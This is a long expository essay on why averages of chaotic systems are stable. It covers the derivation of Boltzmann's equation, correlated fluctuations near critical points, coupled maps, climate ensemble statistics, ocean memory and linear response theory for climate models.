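The left side describes molecules moving freely. On the right, the first product represents molecules with velocity v that collisions add, and the second represents those that collisions remove. The remaining factor is the rate at which molecules with velocities v and w meet at the angle ω. The plus sign limits it to pairs that are approaching each other.

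Multiplying f(v) by f(w) relies on Boltzmann's main assumption, that two molecules about to collide are statistically independent. Physicists call this assumption "molecular chaos", but it is unrelated to sensitive dependence. It can fail if the two molecules have already interacted, directly or through other molecules, because their velocities may then be correlated.

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that entropy can only rise under Boltzmann's equation, while Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If someone reversed every velocity in a gas that had spread out from one corner, it would return to the corner. Mihai explains in *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time* that the molecules in such a gas have extremely precise correlations that encode their earlier collisions, which makes it one of the exceptional states. It is also fragile, because even a tiny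 error in one molecule's direction would knock its neighbours off their return paths within a few nanoseconds.

Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws, though only for a very short time. He considered N hard balls of diameter ε that start at random and almost independently of each other. He let N grow while ε shrank, keeping Nε² constant, so that the average distance a ball travels between collisions stays the same while the fraction of space the balls fill shrinks to zero. Lanford showed that in this limit the fraction of balls in any range of positions and velocities approaches the value from Boltzmann's equation.

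Lanford's proof covers only a small fraction of the average time between collisions, which for air is 0.2 nanoseconds. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025) points out that most particles have not collided once within the time the proof covers. Lanford added up the contributions of all possible collision histories, and that sum converges only for short times. Bodineau and colleagues cite numerical and formal arguments that after about one collision per ball, the groups of balls connected through collisions merge into giant ones.

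Almost fifty years later, Deng, Hani and Ma removed this restriction in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). They divide time into short layers. At the end of each layer, they separate the part of the description in which the balls are independent from the remaining correlations. The independent part follows Boltzmann's equation, and they trace only the correlations back through the earlier layers.

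This works because repeat encounters are rare enough. Each encounter between balls with a shared history closes a loop in the record of collisions. Each loop multiplies the number of possible histories by at most a power of |log ε|, but it multiplies their likelihood by a power of ε. As ε shrinks, the second factor falls much faster than the first grows. The hard part was proving that every loop contributes its own small factor even when thousands intertwine, and most of the paper's nearly 200 pages deal with this.

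By the theorem, the joint distribution of any group of up to |log ε| balls differs from full independence by at most ε^θ, where θ is a positive constant. This bound holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a sufficiently well-behaved solution, which nobody can guarantee in general. The balls also move in infinite space, where they eventually disperse.

If the solution lasts forever, the proof covers a period that grows as ε shrinks, but only like log |log ε|, where ε is the diameter of a molecule divided by the distance between collisions. This expression is about 2 for air and would be only about 5 if ε were 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem therefore describes the limit as ε approaches zero and gives no useful error estimate for a real room.

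Deng, Hani and Ma's second paper, *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2025), takes its title from David Hilbert's request in 1900 for a rigorous derivation of the laws of physics. In it, they move the gas into a box where a ball that leaves through one wall re-enters through the opposite one. They then take a further limit in which collisions become very frequent, and derive standard equations of fluid flow, including the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations with heat. This step requires very smooth solutions, and Bodineau and colleagues note that shock waves are not smooth enough.

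*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that a gas of vanishing density is not a real fluid, because molecules in a liquid always interact with many neighbours. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have explained water, but it has less force for air, whose molecules fill only about 0.04% of the space. The solution claimed in the 2024 paper covers only a rarefied gas of hard spheres. Bodineau and colleagues agree that deriving fluid equations directly from dense particle systems is far from understood, with a complete proof only for particles that also receive random kicks. The problem is also open for molecules that attract or repel each other at any distance, as real ones do.

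Other mathematicians have accepted the first paper more fully than the second. In June 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that they were still working through the details. Bodineau and colleagues, specialists in this problem, cite both papers as preprints. They present the 2024 theorem as proved but write that the 2025 paper "aims at" closing the remaining gaps. Deng received a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 (European Mathematical Society, 2026). The citation mentions the derivation of Boltzmann's equation for rarefied gases but not the fluid equations (International Mathematical Union, *Fields Medals 2026*, 2026).

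For a gas already in equilibrium, a stronger result has passed peer review. *Long-time derivation at equilibrium of the fluctuating Boltzmann equation* (2024), by Bodineau's group, proves that fluctuations in a dilute gas of hard spheres follow a bell curve for arbitrarily long times. This supports the estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ above, which assumed independent molecules.

### When the parts move together

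Averaging works less well on parts that vary together. Suppose every pair among N quantities has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is then Nσ² from the quantities themselves plus N(N−1)ρσ² from the pairs, and dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N

As N grows, the variance of the mean approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. If ρ = 0.01, the variance is about 0.02σ² with a hundred parts and 0.0101σ² with ten thousand, close to the limit of 0.01σ². However many parts there are, their mean is no steadier than the mean of 1/ρ independent parts, and 1/ρ is a hundred in this example.

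In a cubic centimetre of air, a correlation of only 4 × 10⁻²⁰ between every pair of molecules would double the variance of their average. Shared causes easily produce larger correlations. In a room with an open window, a passing weather system can change the pressure by 1%, which is 50 million times the random fluctuation.

When each term is correlated with only a few neighbours, as in the doubling map, the average correlation over all pairs falls as 1/N, so the variance of the average still falls at the usual rate of 1/N.

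Near a critical point, the reach of the correlations itself grows. Carbon dioxide has one at about 31°C and 73 atmospheres, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. A gas normally resists compression, so a patch that happens to become denser soon expands again. Close to the critical point, the attraction between molecules almost cancels this resistance, and dense and thin patches can grow large and last. For the number of molecules in a fixed volume, the relation is

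variance/mean = nk_BTκ

where n is the number of molecules per unit volume, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and κ measures how easily the fluid compresses. In a dilute gas the right side equals 1, which gives the √N rule. At the critical point κ becomes infinite.

As the temperature T approaches the critical temperature T_c, the typical size of the patches grows roughly as |T − T_c|^(−0.63). About a thousandth of a degree from T_c, the patches in carbon dioxide are about as wide as a wavelength of visible light, and they scatter so much light that the clear fluid turns milky.

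At the critical point, the correlation between the densities at two places falls only about as fast as one over the distance between them. Doubling the side of a cube then halves the variance of its average density, whereas in ordinary air it would reduce the variance eightfold. By this rule, the density of a cubic centimetre would fluctuate by roughly one part in ten thousand, compared with one in a hundred billion for independent molecules. Real samples do not quite reach this state, because their own weight compresses the lower layers.

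### Averages that are chaotic themselves

Sometimes the average never settles, however many parts it includes. The physicist Kunihiko Kaneko found this around 1990 in simulations of many logistic maps that influence each other through their mean:

xᵢ(next) = (1−c) f(xᵢ) + c × (mean of f over all N maps)

Here f is the logistic rule and c is the strength of the coupling. When c is large, the maps synchronise. When c is small, they look unrelated. As N increased, the fluctuations of their mean at first shrank as 1/√N, as they would for independent maps, but then stopped shrinking. Kaneko called this a violation of the law of large numbers. In the formula above, this corresponds to a small correlation ρ that does not fall with N, because every map responds to the same mean.

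The theorem still holds, because it never covered parts that depend on each other in this way. With infinitely many maps, the noise from individual maps cancels completely. The histogram of all their values then determines the next histogram exactly, through a closed law like Boltzmann's. But this law need not have a steady solution. A slight change in the mean alters the rule that every map follows, which changes the histogram and therefore the mean again. If this feedback is strong enough, the mean keeps changing.

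Whether that happens depends on the map. *Stochastically stable globally coupled maps with bistable thermodynamic limit* (2008) reviews proofs that, at weak coupling, the effect does not occur in smooth maps that stretch everywhere, because their long-run histograms are smooth. Simulations found it in coupled tent maps, but on a much smaller scale than in maps of the logistic type. The logistic map does not stretch near ½, and its histogram can change abruptly when the rule changes slightly. *Globally Coupled Maps* reports that in one map that does not stretch at every point, the effect seems to occur even at infinitesimal coupling.

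*Collective Chaos* measured how quickly errors grow in the average and confirmed that the average can be chaotic, with motion far simpler than that of the individual maps. *Macroscopic chaos in globally coupled maps*, by Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, used the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which had earlier been used to describe turbulence. Very small errors grew at the fast rate of the individual maps, and larger ones grew at a second rate that could be much slower. According to *Predictability*, the change to the second rate comes when the error is well above 1/√N. For the density of a cubic centimetre of air, 1/√N is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so density measurements accurate to one part in a million show only the slow rate.

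Chaotic parts can also have an average that is not chaotic. *Observable Lyapunov Exponents for Globally Coupled Maps in the Mean-Field Limit* (2026) proves that in coupled maps that stretch uniformly, the average has negative Lyapunov exponents, so differences in the average shrink. The proof does not cover the logistic map.

*Predictability* makes the same comparison for fluids. Errors in molecular motion grow at a rate of roughly one over the time between collisions, typically about 10¹¹ per second, but the motion of the gas as a whole can be regular or chaotic. In the sealed room, friction damps any draught, so two copies with slightly different draughts become more alike. In the earlier example of a 10 m/s wind, small differences in the flow grow some 400 million times more slowly than the typical molecular rate, but still fast enough to make the gusts unpredictable within minutes. Both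 flows obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which are deterministic and do not represent individual molecules.

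## Why climate averages survive unpredictable weather

The atmosphere never settles down the way air in a sealed room does, because the Sun keeps heating the tropics more than the poles. Climate averages are steady anyway, because a long record contains many mostly unrelated spells of weather, and the warm and cold ones largely cancel. Most of these spells last only days, but ocean patterns can last for years or even centuries, which makes some averages much less steady than others.

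### How long an average takes to settle

In the logistic map, successive values are uncorrelated. Weather is more persistent, since a warm day usually follows another warm day. Let ρ(s) be the correlation between temperatures a time s apart. The correlation time τ is the area under ρ(s). If the correlation fades exponentially, it falls to 37% after a time τ.

Over a record of length T, much longer than τ, the average typically differs from the long-run mean by

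σ√(2τ/T)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single value. This is the Green–Kubo formula again, with an integral over time instead of a sum over steps. The record is worth T/(2τ) independent values.

Science of Doom's *Statistics and Climate* (2011) gives the equivalent for n evenly spaced readings. If r is the correlation between one reading and the next, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the typical error is

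σ√[(1+r)/(n(1−r))]

Suppose that daily temperatures in a city typically differ from the seasonal normal by about 4 °C, and that r, the correlation between one day's difference and the next, is 0.8. Then (1+r)/(1−r) is 9, so the average of a 90-day winter varies as much as the average of ten independent days, and is typically 1.3 °C away from the long-run mean. If a butterfly's wing flap in July rearranges the following winter's weather, it typically changes that winter's average by √2 times as much, or 1.8 °C. An analyst who treated the 90 days as independent would expect the average to be only 0.4 °C from the long-run mean, and would often mistake an ordinary winter for a change in the climate.

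Suppose an ocean pattern also warms or cools the city, by only about 0.5 °C but with a correlation time of five years. The table shows how far each influence typically moves an average from its long-run mean, with a correction for short records, where the simple formula overestimates the error.

| Length of average | Effect of weather | Effect of ocean pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 °C | 0.50 °C |
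| 1 year | 0.62 °C | 0.48 °C |
| 10 years | 0.20 °C | 0.38 °C |
| 30 years | 0.11 °C | 0.26 °C |
| 100 years | 0.06 °C | 0.15 °C |

The ocean pattern is eight times weaker than the weather on any given day, and it hardly affects a monthly average. But it affects a 30-year average more than twice as much as the weather does.

### What mathematicians have proved

The error formula assumes that the system has a single long-run mean and that correlations fade fast enough for τ to be finite. Mathematicians have proved both for Lorenz's three equations of 1963, but it took them more than fifty years.

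*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proves that the Lorenz equations have a chaotic attractor, and that the time average of a given continuous quantity approaches the same value from almost every starting state near it. An ordinary simulation cannot prove this, because its rounding errors grow like any other perturbation. Tucker's program followed small rectangles of starting states instead of single points. At each step it rounded upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so the computed region always contained the true states. This method fails near the origin, where the flow slows almost to a standstill, so there he used formulas with proven error bounds.

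Even if time averages converge, the distribution of an ensemble may always depend on its starting state. The hand of a clock spends equal time in every equal part of the dial, so its time averages converge. But a set of clocks that start within a minute of each other will stay within a minute of each other. If the system is mixing, this dependence fades, and wherever on the attractor the ensemble starts, the share of its runs in any region approaches over time the share of time that one long run spends there.

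*The Lorenz attractor is mixing* (Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut) proved this property for Lorenz's equations but left the speed of mixing open. *Rapid mixing for the Lorenz attractor and statistical limit laws* (Araújo, Melbourne and Varandas, 2013) showed that correlations between smooth quantities fade faster than any power of time. *Exponential decay of correlations for nonuniformly hyperbolic flows* (Araújo and Melbourne, 2015) proved that they fade at least as fast as Ce^(−ct), where C and c are positive constants. The sum of the correlations in the variance formula is therefore finite. But the theorem gives no value for c, so it can't be used to calculate how long a record has to be.

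Nobody has proved anything comparable for the real climate. Araújo and colleagues only conjectured that their results extend to similar flows with more than three variables, and a climate model has millions. Climate scientists generally assume that under fixed conditions the atmosphere has one invariant distribution, and that within weeks the probabilities of its later states no longer depend on its starting state. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96*, a 2026 paper on ensemble forecasts, accordingly describes internal variability, the spread of outcomes under identical forcing, as the variability of the invariant distribution.

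Real conditions also change. *Some effects of finite sample size and persistence on meteorological statistics* (1984) points out that the yearly cycle alone makes weather statistics change over time. Researchers can allow for this by comparing the same season in different years. But greenhouse gas concentrations also rise from year to year, so an average over many years combines internal variability with the response to forcing. Researchers can separate the two with an ensemble, which provides many versions of the same year.

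### Thirty versions of one climate

*The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. CESM simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice on a grid with points about 1 degree, or roughly 110 km, apart. The team first ran the model for 1,500 years with conditions held constant at those of 1850. They started a simulation of 1850 to 2100 from year 402 of this control run, and started 29 more runs from that simulation's state on 1 January 1920.

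Twenty-eight of these runs started with air temperatures changed at random by about 10⁻¹⁴ °C, roughly the size of the computer's rounding errors. For technical reasons, the other run started with ocean temperatures shifted by one day. All 30 runs had the same forcing, with historical levels of greenhouse gases and other pollutants up to 2005 and a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5 after that.

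The atmospheres of the 30 runs became unrelated within weeks. Yet by 2100 every run had warmed by about 5 °C, with a spread of only about 0.4 °C. As in the logistic map, a larger starting difference would probably have produced about the same spread.

The global temperature can drift without any forcing. In the control run, its 20-year trends ranged from about −0.2 to +0.2 °C per decade, and the steepest 10-year trends were about twice that. If successive years were independent, halving the period would make typical trends almost three times as steep. The increase may be smaller because the ocean carries some warmth or cold over from one year to the next.

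As greenhouse gas concentrations rise, these unforced trends become less likely to hide the warming. For periods that began between 1990 and 2009, most of the 10-year trends and all of the 20-year trends were upward. For periods that began between 2030 and 2049, no run cooled over either 10 or 20 years.

From the mid-1990s, the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than before, and the cause of this "hiatus" was disputed. The observed trends were within the range of the 30 runs, near its lower end, so internal variability could account for a slowdown of that size. But none of the runs reproduced the full observed cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific, which was a leading explanation for the hiatus. The ensemble is therefore stronger evidence that internal variability can change trends than it is for any particular explanation of the hiatus.

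### Global averages and regional ones

Individual regions varied far more than the globe as a whole. The table contrasts pairs of runs that Kay and colleagues picked from their maps of winter temperature trends. Both runs in each pair had the same forcing.

| Region and period | Change in one run | Change in another run |
|---|---|---|
| East Coast of the United States, 1979–2012 | 3 °C cooler | 3 °C warmer |
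| Much of Eurasia, 1979–2012 | nearly 2 °C cooler | 3 °C warmer |
| Asia, 2013–2046 | 3 °C cooler | 6 °C warmer |

A change of 3 °C over 34 years is about 0.9 °C per decade, more than four times the largest unforced global trend over 20 years. Shifts in the winds help explain the contrast, because winds that bring more Arctic air to one region usually carry milder air to another, and the two changes partly cancel in the global average.

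Averaging the runs also cancels these differences. *40 Earths* (Snider, 2016), which describes the project after it had grown to 40 runs, gives the example of a La Niña in one run offsetting an El Niño in another. (El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, and La Niña is the opposite cool state.) Averaging 30 runs shrinks the random part of a trend by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, leaving mostly the effect of forcing.

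Real weather happens only once, so its trends should look like those of a single model run. It is fairer to test a model by whether the observed trend in a region falls within the spread of its runs than by whether one run, or the ensemble average, matches that trend. Kay and colleagues warn against the second test, which even a perfect model would usually fail.

Internal variability also explains some of the disagreement between climate models. Kay and colleagues compared 34-year winter temperature trends in single runs of 38 models. In many regions, the spread between the models was statistically indistinguishable from the spread between runs of a single model, CESM. CESM's own spread was also similar under the conditions of 1850, in 1979–2012 and in 2013–2046. For this variable, forcing moves the average but has little effect on the variability around it.

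*ArchesClimate* (2025) cites earlier work showing that internal variability is the main source of uncertainty in climate projections for up to about ten years ahead and in projections for individual regions. Over several decades or a century, emissions and the differences between models contribute more uncertainty.

### Temperature, pressure and rain

How many runs does it take to detect a forced change? Suppose that forcing changes some variable by Δ and that internal variability gives the runs a standard deviation of s around that change. The average of N runs then has an error of s/√N. For the forced change to exceed twice this error, the ensemble needs

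N > 4(s/Δ)²

A change as large as s needs more than four runs, and a change one-fifth as large needs more than a hundred.

Temperature does well by this measure because greenhouse gases warm nearly every region. Sea-level pressure does worse. It depends on the weight of the air overhead, and the total weight of the atmosphere hardly changes, so a lasting rise in one place requires a fall elsewhere. Forced changes in pressure therefore tend to be small, while passing weather systems cause large ones.

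Polvani and Solomon (2014), in *Using the CESM1-CAM5 Large Ensemble to study the predictability*, recall an earlier ensemble in which it took a very large number of runs to detect changes in sea-level pressure. But they found that as few as ten runs were enough to detect changes over the twenty-first century in the latitude and strength of the mid-latitude jets, the belts of strong westerly wind. These measures may be steadier than pressure at a single place because they combine winds from a wide area.

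Another difficulty with rainfall at one place is that much of it comes in a few large bursts. Suppose a season brings ten storms on average, at random times, and their rainfall varies widely (following an exponential distribution). The season's total then typically differs from its long-run mean by √(2/10), or 45%. An average over a region that gets a hundred independent storms a season varies by only 14%. Even this much variation would hide a lasting change of a few percent for many years.

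Extremes are also rare by definition, so a single run contains few of them. Kay and colleagues found that heatwaves became more intense, longer and more frequent everywhere between the 2010s and the 2040s. These increases were statistically significant in nearly every region when all 30 runs were used, but far fewer were significant in one randomly chosen run.

### Predicting a season from the ocean

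Some seasonal averages are predictable months ahead because the ocean changes slowly. The top two or three metres of seawater can store as much heat as all the air above them. A warm patch of ocean can therefore outlast many changes of weather, and it makes some kinds of weather more likely. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) gives periods of two to seven years for the El Niño cycle and 60 to 70 years for a similar cycle in the Atlantic.

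A seasonal forecast can predict only the part of an average that comes from such slow changes. If they cause a share F of the variance, the best possible forecast has a correlation of √F with the outcome. In the city described earlier, the ocean pattern causes about 14% of the variance in average winter temperature, so even a forecast based on perfect knowledge of the ocean would have a correlation of only 0.37.

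García-Morales, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Why is Seasonal Climate Predictable Beyond the Limit of Deterministic Predictability*, report a much stronger connection for the Indian summer monsoon. For each calendar month, they lined up past years and measured how widely rainfall varied in the following months. From this they estimated that the monsoon's own history is useful for predicting about six months ahead. Yet an index of the state of the tropical oceans had a correlation of 0.84 with monsoon rainfall 18 months later, which corresponds to 71% of the variance.

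That correlation probably overstates how well the index would forecast future monsoons. The index uses the depth of the 20 °C layer in the ocean, a measure of how much warm water lies near the surface. The researchers weighted each location by how well its December depth matched rainfall 18 months later, and kept only the statistically significant locations. They tested the index on the same 136 monsoons. Even if the oceans had no influence on the monsoon, about one location in twenty would pass the significance test by chance, and an index built from them would still fit the rainfall record used to select them. A convincing test would build the index from some years and use it to forecast others.

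The study also offers an explanation of how such a long lead could be possible. Its model has two chaotic patterns, one for the monsoon and one for the ocean, each of which influences the other:

∂A/∂t = A + (1 + ia₁)∇²A − (1 + ia₃)|A|²A − γB
κ ∂B/∂t = B + (1 + ib₁)∇²B − (1 + ib₃)|B|²B + γA

A describes the monsoon and B the ocean. The ∇² terms spread each pattern to neighbouring places, the cubic terms limit its strength, and κ makes the ocean change more slowly. The constant γ sets the strength of the coupling. In one simulation with γ = 0.8, the correlation between the averages of the two patterns was only 0.2 at the same moment, but 0.89 when the ocean's average was taken 18 months after the monsoon's. With γ = 0, the averages were unrelated.

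The monsoon in this model follows the ocean with a delay, so today's ocean data contain information about a later monsoon that today's rainfall data do not. The six-month limit came from rainfall data alone and does not apply to forecasts that also use ocean data. The simulation shows that two chaotic systems can behave this way. It is weak evidence that the real monsoon does, because the equations leave out most of the physics and the researchers chose the constants.

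El Niño seems to be more predictable from some states than from others. García-Morales and colleagues estimate a limit of about 10 months for forecasts that start at the peak of an El Niño and about 30 months for those that start from a La Niña. These limits are rough because they come from comparing past events in a similar phase, not from nearly identical states.

### What the ocean remembers

The CESM experiment also leaves out uncertainty about the ocean's starting state. All 30 runs began with essentially the same ocean, although Kay and colleagues note that the starting state can affect the deepest waters for up to several thousand years. The ensemble therefore shows only the range of outcomes that an unpredictable atmosphere can produce from one ocean state.

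*Uncertainty in Preindustrial Global Ocean Initialization Can Yield Irreducible Uncertainty* (Singh, Goldenson and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of the ocean's starting state, using 50 runs of a Canadian climate model from 1950 to 2100. The runs formed five groups of ten. Runs within a group started from the same ocean state and differed only by tiny changes to the atmosphere, so differences between the group averages showed the influence of the starting ocean.

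In most regions, differences in the upper ocean faded within about two decades. In the deep ocean, differences of around 0.1 °C lasted all 150 years. They reached the surface mainly around Antarctica, where deep water rises. There, the starting ocean accounted for up to a quarter of the variance in surface temperature trends and in the heat the ocean absorbed. Some of that share is due to chance, because with ten runs per group, the group averages would differ enough to account for about a tenth of the variance even if the starting ocean had no effect.

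Most of the differences in the deep ocean came from a flaw in the model. Its deep ocean cooled by about 0.1 °C per century even under constant conditions, and the five groups branched off at 50-year intervals during this drift. Their total ocean heat initially differed by up to 350 zettajoules (1 zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), compared with a rise of about 3,500 zettajoules by 2100 due to forcing. Correcting for the drift reduced the initial difference to 60 zettajoules and removed the starting ocean's influence on the rising water near Antarctica.

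The experiment is therefore better evidence about errors in the starting ocean state than about natural variability. Such errors are hard to avoid because measurements of the deep ocean are sparse, especially before 2001. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that the deep Pacific is still cooler because of the Little Ice Age, a cold period around 1700. They also cite a 2016 study by Hawkins and colleagues, in which runs of a simpler climate model started from different phases of the Atlantic circulation. Even after a century, temperature trends varied significantly more among those runs than among runs that started from a single ocean state.

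## How averages respond to a lasting change

Even differences in the deep ocean eventually fade if conditions stay fixed. A one-off perturbation changes only the system's state, so it alters the sequence of weather but not the long-run statistics. The exception is a system with several regimes, which a perturbation can move from one regime to another, as the next section discusses. A forcing changes the equations and therefore the invariant distribution, so the averages move towards new values.

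### A pulse of heat and a lasting imbalance

The simplest climate model treats the Earth's surface as one body, whose temperature is T degrees above its old equilibrium:

C dT/dt = F − αT

Here F is the forcing, the extra energy coming in per square metre, α is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and C is the heat capacity.

In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.9 W/m² and an eventual warming, known as the equilibrium climate sensitivity, of about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Dividing the forcing by the warming gives an α of about 1.3 W/m² per degree. If C is the heat capacity of the top 70 m of the ocean, temperature differences shrink to 37% of their initial size in a time C/α, or about five years.

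The table compares doubled carbon dioxide with a single burst that delivers a year's worth of the same extra heat all at once.

| Years later | Warming after one burst | Warming under lasting forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 °C | 0 °C |
| 1 | 0.49 °C | 0.54 °C |
| 5 | 0.22 °C | 1.90 °C |
| 10 | 0.08 °C | 2.59 °C |
| 20 | 0.01 °C | 2.95 °C |
| 50 | 0.00003 °C | 3.00 °C |

The burst is about 63 zettajoules, roughly a hundred times the energy humanity uses in a year, but its effect disappears within decades because the planet radiates the heat away and nothing replaces it. By contrast, much of the carbon dioxide from a large release stays in the air for centuries and keeps trapping heat, so a single release acts as a forcing.

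A lasting forcing amounts to a rapid series of small bursts, and the warming at any moment is the sum of what remains of them:

T(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(t−s) F(s) ds

The Green's function G is the response to a burst of unit size as a function of the time since the burst. G can be used to predict the response to any schedule of forcing. For example, carbon dioxide that rises by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. The forcing is nearly proportional to the logarithm of the concentration, so it rises in nearly a straight line, and the one-body model warms by 2.8 °C by year 70. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8 °C. The one-body model warms too fast because it leaves out the deep ocean, which absorbs heat for centuries. A useful prediction needs a more realistic Green's function.

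### Ruelle's formula

The one-body model has no weather, but in a chaotic model it isn't obvious that the averages change in proportion to the forcing. If they do for small enough forcings, the system has linear response, which means that the long-run average is a differentiable function of the size of the forcing.

Ruelle (2009), in *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, sets out the formula for this response. Let f be the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and let the forcing shift each new state x by a small amount X(x). The long-run average of a quantity A then changes by

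δ⟨A⟩ = Σ ⟨X · ∇(A∘fⁿ)⟩, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

A∘fⁿ is the value that A will have n steps later, and its gradient ∇ measures how strongly that value depends on the present state. The angle brackets stand for an average over the unforced system's invariant distribution. The forcing nudges the system at every step. The formula calculates how much the nudge from n steps ago changes A now, averages this over all the states the unforced system visits, and adds up the results for every n. Evaluating the right-hand side does not require running the forced system.

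This sum can stay finite even though the effect of a nudge grows exponentially with n, because the effects differ in sign from one state to another and, in a suitable system, cancel. *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters, 2016) gives an example based on the map that doubles a number and drops the whole part. It adds a small term, ε sin(4πx), to the rule and follows the average of cos(2πx), which is zero without that term. The n = 0 term of Ruelle's sum is −π. The sensitivity doubles with each later term but averages to exactly zero, so the total response is −πε. With ε = 0.01, the average moves to about −0.031, while any single trajectory soon becomes unrecognisable.

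In general, a nudge can have one component along directions where nearby states converge and another along directions where they separate. The first component dies out. Ruelle rewrites the average effect of the second as a correlation between present and later values, and this correlation fades as the system mixes.

The proof requires the system to be uniformly hyperbolic, which means that at every point of the attractor, each direction is a combination of stretching and shrinking ones, with rates that never fall below a fixed minimum. (In continuous time, the direction of motion is exempt.) The version of the theorem in *Linear response, or else* (Baladi, 2014) also requires the system to mix, and the rule, the forcing and the quantity A to be smooth. Nobody has shown that a climate model meets these conditions. But they aren't strictly necessary. Ruelle mentions numerical studies in which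 Lorenz's three equations, which are not quite uniformly hyperbolic, also seem to respond linearly.

### Predicting what a climate model will do

For systems near equilibrium, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem gives the response from natural fluctuations alone. Ruelle explains that kicking such a system is equivalent to waiting for a spontaneous fluctuation with the same effect. The climate is far from equilibrium, and a forcing can push it off its attractor into states that no spontaneous fluctuation reaches. Even a long record of natural variability may therefore not contain all the information needed to predict the response.

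Evaluating Ruelle's formula directly is also hard, because it mixes stretching and shrinking directions. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) describes a way to avoid this, borrowed from optics laboratories. Researchers raise the forcing abruptly in an ensemble of runs and record how the average changes. The average's rate of change over time gives the Green's function, which they can use to predict the response to a different schedule of forcing.

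*Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) reports such a test on PLASIM, a simplified climate model. The Green's function derived from a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide accurately predicted the model's global temperature when carbon dioxide instead rose by 1% a year. *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory* (2015) used 200 runs of a sudden doubling to project global rainfall as well as temperature.

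*Beyond Forcing Scenarios* (2019) made the first century-long predictions of this kind with a model that fully couples the atmosphere and ocean. It reports excellent skill in predicting slow changes in two large ocean currents, the Atlantic overturning circulation and the current around Antarctica. The ocean responds so slowly that the Green's function had to cover 2,000 years.

These tests show that a climate model's averages can respond almost linearly even though the model is chaotic. They can't show whether the model is right, because a Green's function calculated from the model includes its errors. *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory* reports that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed its model by about 4.9 °C, while *A new framework for climate sensitivity and prediction* (2014) reports 8.1 °C, far above the IPCC's likely range.

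Response theory also provides a test for climate emulators, which learn to imitate the climate from data. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) argues that an emulator has to get the response to a pulse right before anyone can trust its response to forcing. Researchers can check this for an emulator of a simple numerical model by perturbing that model thousands of times. They can't perturb the Earth this way, so for an emulator trained on observations they must rely on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem.

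### When the averages jump

Linear response can fail badly in the logistic map. Replacing the 4 in its rule with an adjustable number a gives a rule that takes x to ax(1−x). Many values of a give chaos, but each of them has other values arbitrarily close to it for which almost every trajectory settles into a repeating cycle.

Some of these cycles occur just below a = 4. Each contains the value ½, which the map sends almost to 1 and then almost to 0. From there the value roughly quadruples at each step until it returns to ½. A longer cycle spends more of its time near zero, so its average is lower.

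| a | Long-run behaviour | Long-run average | Typical time to reach the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | chaos | 0.5 | – |
| 3.9903 | cycle of 5 | 0.34 | 500 steps |
| 3.9999906 | cycle of 10 | 0.17 | 500,000 steps |
| 4 − 9 × 10⁻¹² | cycle of 20 | 0.085 | 500 billion steps |

The average approaches zero as *a* approaches 4 through such values, but it is ½ when *a* equals 4. Baladi cites a general theorem of this kind by Hans Thunberg, and a result by Neil Dobbs and Mike Todd in which the statistics do not converge even though every value of *a* in the sequence gives chaos.

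Leaving out the awkward values removes the jumps but does not restore linear response, because the map is flat at ½. There it squeezes nearby values together, which produces a spike in the histogram at a/4, the value that follows ½. Each further step carries the spike to a new place. (At a = 4, all the spikes fall at 0 and 1, where the invariant density is high.) If the map stretches differences twofold per step, the spike after twenty more steps is about a thousand times weaker than the first, but a change in a moves it about a million times as fast. The contributions to Ruelle's sum therefore grow instead of shrinking.

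Ruelle expects this to matter little in physics, because noise would hide the small, fast spikes. Similarly, disturbances much larger than a trillionth would keep knocking trajectories out of the cycle of 20.

Even for the logistic map, Gottwald and colleagues needed about a million observations to detect the failure of linear response reliably, and more for smaller changes in a. They conclude that an apparently linear response in a climate model could simply mean that the runs were too short to reveal the failure.

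### Why many units can respond smoothly

Linear response fails for a single logistic map. To argue that it should hold in a system with millions of variables, physicists often appeal to Giovanni Gallavotti and Eddie Cohen's "chaotic hypothesis" that large systems behave in practice as if they were uniformly hyperbolic. Wormell and Gottwald (2018), in *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems*, object that this isn't enough, because even if the hypothesis is true of both the forced and the unforced system, it doesn't establish how the two are related.

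They looked for the answer in differences between the units. Suppose that each unit is a logistic map with its own value of a, and that ν(a) describes how common each value is. Let Ā(a) be the long-run average of one unit, which jumps about as a changes. If a forcing adds ε to every unit's value, the average over the whole population is

∫ Ā(a+ε) ν(a) da = ∫ Ā(a) ν(a−ε) da

The right-hand side depends on ε only through ν. If ν is smooth, the population average changes smoothly, however jagged Ā is. Individual units still jump, but at different values of ε.

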